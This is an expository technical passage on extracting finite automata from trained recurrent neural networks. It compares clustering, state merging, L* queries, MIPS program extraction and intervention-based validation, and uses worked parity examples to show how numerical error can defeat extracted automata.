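Lee's network moves its hidden state to states that its designer defined in advance. In an ordinary trained network, we have to find the states ourselves. Automaton extraction does this by building a finite automaton intended to reproduce the network's behaviour. The automaton can agree with the network on every test string, but we can't infer from this agreement how much numerical error the network tolerates.

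### Clustering hidden states

The most direct way to extract an automaton is to cluster the network's hidden vectors and treat each cluster as a state. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* uses a version of this method as a baseline, with k-means grouping the vectors into 20 clusters. A majority vote among the vectors in a cluster determines whether the state accepts, and another vote for each symbol determines the next state.

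The votes can hide differences between vectors in the same cluster. If 60 of 100 vectors move to cluster B on some symbol and the other 40 move to cluster C, the automaton contains only the move to B.

An older method by Omlin and Giles cuts the hidden-state space into boxes by dividing each unit's range into equal intervals. It starts from the box containing the initial hidden state, tries every input symbol, and adds each new box it reaches to the automaton as a state. It uses a single hidden vector to determine all the transitions out of a box. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, tried this with two intervals per unit. Even their smallest networks had $2^{50}$ boxes, and the method often produced more than 60,000 states without finishing in 1,000 seconds.

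### Merging the states of a prefix tree

*Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* starts with many states and reduces their number. It first builds a prefix tree, with one state for every prefix of the sample strings. For example, the string 10 contributes states for the empty string, 1 and 10. Each state stores the network's output and hidden vector after reading that prefix.

The method then merges two states if the network gives the same answer at both and the cosine similarity of their hidden vectors is above $1-\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is usually 0.01. Merging creates loops, so the automaton can also process strings outside the sample. Finally, the method reduces the automaton to the smallest equivalent one.

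With 300 sample strings, this method recovered the right automaton for six of the seven Tomita languages in every run. For the seventh, it succeeded in three of five runs and averaged 99.6% accuracy, while k-means scored 57%. The result depends on $\kappa$, and at 0.5 the method merged so many states for one language that the automaton accepted only the empty string.

The threshold has a clear meaning for saturated networks. If two corners of a 100-unit tanh network differ in the sign of one unit, their cosine similarity is 0.98, so a threshold of 0.99 keeps them apart. The paper proves that this still works when the hidden vectors, scaled to length 1, are within a distance $\epsilon$ of their corners, provided that

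$$\sqrt\kappa<\sqrt2\left(\frac1{\sqrt d}-\epsilon\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of units. For $d=100$ and $\kappa=0.01$, this allows an $\epsilon$ of up to 0.029.

The method can also extract a correct automaton from a fragile network. In the second-order parity network with $H=1$, the difference between the two units roughly halves at every step. From the third symbol on, all its hidden vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.99, and the sign of the difference still gives the right answer. With sample strings of 10 symbols, the method would therefore return the two-state parity automaton, although the network loses the parity after about 24 symbols in float32.

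### Querying the network with L*

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, learns an automaton from the answers to two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a given string is in the language. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton is correct and returns a counterexample if it is not.

For parity, L* first queries the empty string, 0 and 1. The network accepts only 1, so 1 must lead to a different state from the empty string. L* then queries 10, which the network accepts, and 11, which it rejects. These five results are enough for L* to propose the two-state automaton. If a counterexample turns up, L* uses it to find an ending that separates two strings it had treated as equivalent, and adds a state.

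A network can answer membership queries directly, but an exact equivalence query would require comparing it with an automaton on infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues approximate this query by building a second automaton from regions of hidden-state space, starting with a single region. If one region contains hidden vectors that belong to two different L* states, the algorithm finds an ending that should separate the states and runs the network on the resulting strings. This either produces a counterexample to the L* automaton or shows that the region is too coarse, in which case the algorithm splits it. Every counterexample is a real disagreement with the network, but the network may still differ from both automata when they agree with each other.

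Weiss and colleagues took less than two seconds to recover the right automaton from GRUs trained on each of the seven Tomita languages. Their method recovered exactly the target language from 36 of 54 GRUs and LSTMs trained on random regular languages.

The method also found mistakes that ordinary tests had missed. An LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses was 100% accurate on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but it wrongly accepted "25.net". The method found this error within seconds, whereas random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds.

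L* builds its automaton only from the network's answers, so it gives no direct evidence about margins. The two-unit parity networks with $H=10$ and $H=4.6$ give the same answers to the five membership queries above. The equivalence query would have to try a string with about 50 zeros in a row to tell them apart. The region-based search uses hidden states only to find counterexamples and does not measure how far those states are from a threshold. More generally, Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, found that networks with equal performance on a task can work very differently inside.

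### From hidden states to a program

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) turned recurrent networks into short Python programs. Their method, MIPS, first searches for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly on test data. It then rewrites the weights in a simpler but equivalent form and rounds any weight within 0.01 of an integer to that integer.

Next, MIPS looks for a discrete code in the hidden states. If they form $2^b$ clusters, it tries to label each cluster with $b$ bits. If they lie on a regular grid, or lattice, it labels each point with integers. For example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 differ by multiples of 1.5, so MIPS can write them as $1.5k+0.2$ with $k$ equal to 1, 2, 4 and 5.

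With these labels, the network's update becomes a lookup table that gives the next label for each old label and input. Symbolic regression then searches for the shortest formula that reproduces the table. In a network that adds two binary numbers, 10,000 hidden vectors formed four tight clusters, which encoded the output bit and the carry bit. MIPS recovered the usual method of adding column by column from these clusters. Michaud and colleagues also used a program verifier to prove that this program adds any two binary numbers correctly, but the proof does not cover the network it came from.

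MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including parity and addition modulo 3, but not addition modulo 4 to 8. All the networks had perfect test accuracy, so a network can give the right answers without a code that MIPS can read.

Michaud and colleagues describe two main causes of failure. In some networks, the hidden states are close to a lattice, but noise or curvature puts a few wrong integers into the lookup table, so no simple formula fits the table. This happened when the task was to compute the difference between the absolute values of two successive numbers. Other networks, such as those that find the most frequent number so far, compute with continuous quantities, so there may be no finite set of states to find.

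A bent lattice can still be robust if its points are far apart and attract nearby vectors, and a clean lattice does not guarantee robustness. Suppose a network counts ones with the update $h'=0.998h+x$ and rounds $h$ to give its answer. After 20 ones, $h$ is about 19.6 and the answer is correct, but after 30 ones, $h$ is about 29.1 and the answer is 29. MIPS would round the weight to 1, so its program would count correctly at both lengths and would not reveal the network's error.

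### Kolen's objection

The best-known criticism of automaton extraction is Kolen's *Fool's Gold* (1993). Kolen starts from automata theory, where two situations are the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for all possible future inputs. Clustering instead groups hidden vectors that are close together now. In a network that amplifies small differences, close vectors can later lead to very different outputs.

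Kolen's example is a network of three tanh units whose output, A or B, depends on the sign of the first unit. He started it from 1,000 points within a ball of radius 0.01. At first all the points gave the same output, but by the seventh update they lay on both sides of the output boundary. After 50 updates they had spread over the whole region in which the network's state moves. An observer who treated the ball as one state would see it lead to different outputs, seemingly at random, although the network is deterministic. Treating smaller regions as states only delays this, because the differences between points keep growing.

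We can construct a parity network with the same problem. Its hidden state is a single number $h$ between 0 and 1, which starts at 0.4. On a 0, $h$ stays the same. On a 1, the network computes

$$h'=\max(0,2h)-\max(0,4h-2).$$

This update doubles $h$ if it is below 0.5 and gives $2-2h$ otherwise, so 0.4 becomes 0.8 and 0.8 becomes 0.4. If we decode values below 0.6 as "even" and the rest as "odd", the network computes parity perfectly in exact arithmetic. But the update has a slope of 2 or −2, so each 1 in the input doubles any small error in $h$. The table shows the effect of storing $h$ in bfloat16.

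| Ones read | $h$ in exact arithmetic | $h$ in bfloat16 | Decoded parity in bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4004 | even |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8008 | odd |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4063 | even |
| 7 | 0.8 | 0.75 | odd |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | even |
| 9 | 0.8 | 1 | odd |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0 | even |
| 11 | 0.8 | 0 | even (wrong) |

After ten ones $h$ reaches 0 and stays there, so the network outputs "even" from then on. Storing 0.4 at the start causes the only rounding error in this run, since the later operations are exact. In float32 the first wrong output comes after 27 ones, and in float64 after 55.

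On strings of up to 15 symbols in float32, every hidden state is within 0.0002 of 0.4 or 0.8. Clustering would find two tight groups with consistent transitions, and L* would propose the same two-state automaton. But every region around 0.4, however small, contains values that eventually give the wrong parity. For example, a network started at 0.41 gives the wrong parity after seven ones.

Kolen also argues that a system's apparent complexity comes partly from how the observer divides its states into regions. In the example, rods rotate at different constant speeds, and an observer records at regular intervals whether the tip of a rod is on the left or the right. The records consist of runs of "right" followed by runs of "left" of almost equal length. Recognising all such patterns takes a context-free grammar, which is more powerful than a finite automaton. If the observer divides the circle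 into three regions instead of two, the patterns need a still more powerful, context-sensitive grammar, although the rods have not changed.

Kolen accepts that this matters little to an engineer who keeps only the automaton, but it does matter if the automaton is meant to explain the network.

### When the automaton is really there

Networks that contract do not behave like Kolen's example. Casey proved that a network that performs a finite-state computation robustly has separate regions for the automaton's states. Blair and Pollack note that Casey also concluded from this that extraction on a grid will find the automaton if the grid is fine enough. Kolen's objection therefore applies to networks whose robustness nobody has established, and does not show that every extracted automaton is an illusion.

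Some trained networks did seem to follow automata. *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata*, from the same period, found that networks trained on short strings often classified every test string correctly, at lengths of up to 1,000. Das and Mozer's training method treats the hidden state as a discrete state with added noise and learns to recover that discrete state.

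Extraction can also use Kolen's definition of a state. Blair and Pollack start with two regions of the hidden space, one where the network accepts and one where it rejects. They split any region in which the same symbol leads to different regions, and repeat until every transition is unambiguous. Two hidden vectors end up in the same region only if they lead to the same outputs after all further strings. For one network whose hidden states formed no visible clusters, this procedure still found an automaton with seven states, though the task needs only four.

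In practice, Blair and Pollack round each hidden state to the nearest grid point, which can give misleading results. A grid with a spacing of 0.005 contains both 0.4 and 0.8, so the procedure would find a perfect two-state automaton in our expanding network. We would also have to start the network from neighbouring points to expose the problem.

### Do hidden states cluster by meaning?

Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden-State Vectors and Semantic Structures*, tested the assumption behind clustering. They trained 1,416 simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs of several sizes on 59 regular languages with known minimal automata, and kept the 1,350 networks that were at least 80% accurate.

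For each hidden vector, they recorded the automaton state that the same string leads to. They then measured how mixed each cluster is. If $p_q$ is the fraction of a cluster's vectors that belong to automaton state $q$, and the automaton has $|Q|$ states, the cluster's ambiguity is

$$-\sum_q p_q\log_{|Q|}p_q.$$

A cluster that contains only one state scores 0, and an even mixture of all states scores 1. For parity, a cluster with 90 "even" vectors and 10 "odd" ones scores 0.47. The table shows how often a method separated the states perfectly, where $n$ is the number of states in the minimal automaton. The last column covers 600 networks trained on context-free languages, which require a stack. For these networks, the comparison uses only the state of the machine that controls the stack.

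| Method | Regular languages | Context-free languages |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, trained on the correct states | 91% | 7% |
| k-means with $n$ clusters | 4% | 0% |
| k-means with $8n$ clusters | 58% | 2% |
| Mean shift with narrow clusters | 99% | 43% |

The networks rarely had exactly one cluster per automaton state and usually spread each state over several, as the two-unit parity network does when it represents "even" by both (0, 0) and (1, 1). As Muškardin and colleagues point out, the mean-shift result is partly trivial because the method found up to 1,500 clusters, many of which group few vectors.

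The correlation between accuracy and ambiguity was −0.80 for regular languages and −0.01 for context-free ones. So accurate networks tend to group strings by automaton state when a finite automaton can solve the task. That makes clustering a reasonable starting point for such networks, but even with $8n$ clusters the ambiguity reached 0.67 in the worst case.

The study addresses only part of Kolen's objection. Its strings had at most 15 symbols, and our expanding network would get a perfect score at that length. Low ambiguity shows that the clusters match the automaton on the tested strings, but not that the network pulls nearby vectors back into a cluster. Testing that requires disturbing the network, as Oliva and Lago-Fernández did.

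### Continuous inputs and unavoidable ties

In all these tasks the input symbols are exact, so a network can in principle keep every decision far from its threshold. This is impossible in one task from *AlgZoo*, a collection of small networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published in January 2026. In that task, a ReLU network reads a short sequence of real numbers and has to give the position of the second largest.

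With two numbers, the task is to find the smaller one. ARC gives exact weights for a network with two hidden units. After reading $x_0$ and $x_1$, its units hold

$$\max(0,x_1-x_0)\quad\text{and}\quad\max(0,x_0-x_1).$$

If the first of these is positive, the network classifies $x_0$ as smaller, and otherwise $x_1$. The margin is the difference between the two inputs, so it shrinks to zero as they approach a tie. Other weights could enlarge the margin by a constant factor, but any continuous score that is positive on one side of the tie and negative on the other must pass through zero.

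The trained version has 10 parameters and makes a mistake on about one in 13,000 random pairs. ARC can explain this rate from the weights. Over part of the input space, the network compares $a_0x_0$ with $a_1x_1$. The coefficients $a_0$ and $a_1$ should be equal but differ by about one part in $2^{11}$, so the network gets some pairs wrong when the two numbers differ by less than about 0.05%. If rounding the weights increased the mismatch to one part in $2^8$, the unit roundoff of bfloat16, the same calculation would give an error rate of about one in 1,600.

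A small perturbation thus always changes some answers in this task, but only near ties. About one in 1,800 pairs of random numbers from a standard normal distribution differ by less than 0.001. A sensible measure of robustness here is how fast the error rate rises as the perturbation grows, whereas for parity we can require that no answer changes. The sequences also have a fixed length, so errors cannot accumulate indefinitely.

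By ARC's standard, an explanation of a network should predict the network's accuracy from its weights at least as precisely as testing on random inputs does with the same amount of computation. The largest network that ARC more or less understands has 32 parameters and is 98.5% accurate on three numbers.

The next network that ARC studied closely has 16 hidden units and 432 parameters, and is 95.3% accurate on ten numbers. ARC found units that approximately store the largest number so far, and others that store the largest number with one position left out. The researchers used this idea to build a 22-unit network by hand that is 99% accurate. But they could not explain the dense connections of most of the trained network's units, and their approximations became less accurate for more complicated units.

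Readers have since made some progress. In a comment under ARC's post, one showed that the two largest numbers so far, together with the time since the largest appeared, predict the activity of four units with $R^2=0.992$. Another found that removing almost any unit badly damages accuracy. In an August talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still described these networks as remarkably hard to interpret fully. So even for a network with 432 parameters, we do not yet have an explanation precise enough to predict its error rate, let alone the effect of a small change in its weights.

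### Intervening on a running network

An automaton that only summarises a network's outputs may not describe what happens inside the network. To test whether it does, researchers change the hidden state during a run and check whether the network reacts as the automaton predicts. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) states the general condition that changing the network and then decoding should give the same result as decoding first and then making the corresponding change in the simpler model.

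One such change is a swap, which *PLOT* (2026) defines for any chosen part of a network. We run the network on a base input and on a source input, then copy that part's value from the source run into the base run. If the base run has reached "even" and the source run has reached "odd", the base run should continue after the swap as if it had reached "odd".

Swapping the whole hidden state of a simple recurrent network proves little. The hidden state is all that the network carries forward, so the swap is equivalent to running the network on another test string, made of the first part of the source string followed by the rest of the base string. A swap is more informative if it copies only the units or directions that supposedly store the algorithm's state.

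*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) reports a test of this kind on networks that control an agent. From a normal start, the networks typically took about 250 steps to settle on a solution. When the experimenters inserted a hidden state saved from a successful run, the number fell to about 50. It stayed at 50 when they kept only a few important directions of that state and randomised the rest, but returned to 250 when they randomised the important directions instead. The networks could therefore still use the information in those directions after large changes to the rest of the state. The experiment does not show how precise the values in the important directions have to be.

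*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) applied swaps to GRUs and LSTMs that had learned to count objects and then produce the same number of responses. In some GRUs, swapping a count after a suitable linear change of coordinates gave the predicted behaviour more than 95% of the time. This supports the view that the networks store the count as a separate variable, although a network whose count drifts can still pass this test on short inputs.

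A badly chosen swap can make a robust network look broken. In the two-unit parity network with $H=10$, both (0, 0) and (1, 1) mean "even". If we copy only the first unit's value from a run in (0, 0) to a run in (1, 1), we get (0, 1), a state the network never reaches on its own. If the next input is 1, the network answers "even" instead of "odd". *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns of the same problem with simple ablations, which remove or overwrite part of a network and can push its activations outside their normal range.

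### Four conditions for a valid interpretation

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes four conditions that cover both the internal steps and the final output. The conditions require a decoding map and a map in the other direction, which turns each abstract state into a typical hidden vector, such as a cluster centre. The case studies are transformers, but the conditions also apply to a recurrent network if we treat each update as one component.

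| Condition | Test for a recurrent network | What a pass can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | After each symbol, the decoded hidden state matches the automaton's state | Drift that has not yet crossed a boundary |
| Component equivalence | From a visited hidden state, one update and one automaton transition lead to the same decoded state | Rare errors that add up over many steps |
| Prefix replaceability | The automaton reads the first part of a string, and the network finishes from the matching typical vector with the same answer | Errors in the original hidden state, which the typical vector does not contain |
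| Component replaceability | The automaton replaces one update in the middle of a run, and the final answer stays the same | Instability that the replacement repairs |

Each condition has to hold with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ on random inputs. Palumbo and colleagues stress that correct single steps do not guarantee a correct run. If each update independently disagrees with the automaton 1% of the time, about 63% of runs with 100 symbols contain at least one disagreement. They also point out that researchers who use swaps usually compare only the outputs, without directly checking that the intermediate states match.

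Even if 1,000 random strings produce no failure, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate extends to about 0.4%. This bound applies only to strings of the same kind, so random strings would still miss the failure of the parity network with $H=4.6$. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a similar problem in other networks, where an explanation can look faithful on the data used to find it but fail on new data.

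The replacement tests can hide the weakness we are concerned with, because inserting a typical hidden vector removes any accumulated error. If we insert one after every symbol, even the parity network with $H=4$ gives the right answer on strings of any length, although it loses the parity without these replacements. The four-unit ReLU network and our expanding network also pass all four tests on short strings.

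A complicated decoding map can also make the check misleading. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) asks whether tests of this kind are sufficient when the map may be nonlinear. For example, the packed stack stores a whole string in the digits of one number. A complicated map could read all the digits, count the ones and report the parity. In exact arithmetic, its result would match the automaton after every symbol, even though the network only stores its input and the map does all the counting. Requiring a simple map, such as signs or nearest cluster centres, rules this out. The same problem is why a check should include the network's own output layer.

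### Following errors through time

A recurrent network may use different units at different moments, and averaging over a whole run can hide this. *MechInterp for Recurrent Computation*, a 2026 conference paper, therefore disables parts of a network during short time windows. It combines this with the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a small change in one hidden state affects the next. On artificial tasks with known mechanisms, the method identified the right groups of units with high precision.

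The same Jacobians can help measure robustness. Multiplying them along a run gives the factor by which a very small error grows or shrinks. In our expanding network, this factor doubles in size with every 1. In the parity network with $H=10$, an error in the stored difference shrinks about 50-fold when the network stays in "odd" on a 0. A Jacobian describes only very small errors along the run where we calculate it, so we cannot use it to tell how large an error the network can tolerate or what happens on other strings.

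We can close some of these gaps with a small change to the replacement test. We insert a random vector within a distance $e$ of a state's typical vector, instead of the typical vector itself, add new errors at the following steps, and compare the decoded states with the automaton's. Our expanding network would fail this test within a few ones for $e=0.01$, while the parity network with $H=10$ would pass with errors of up to 0.075 in each unit. The recovery test by Oliva and Lago-Fernández is similar, but it uses a single disturbance and only five further symbols.
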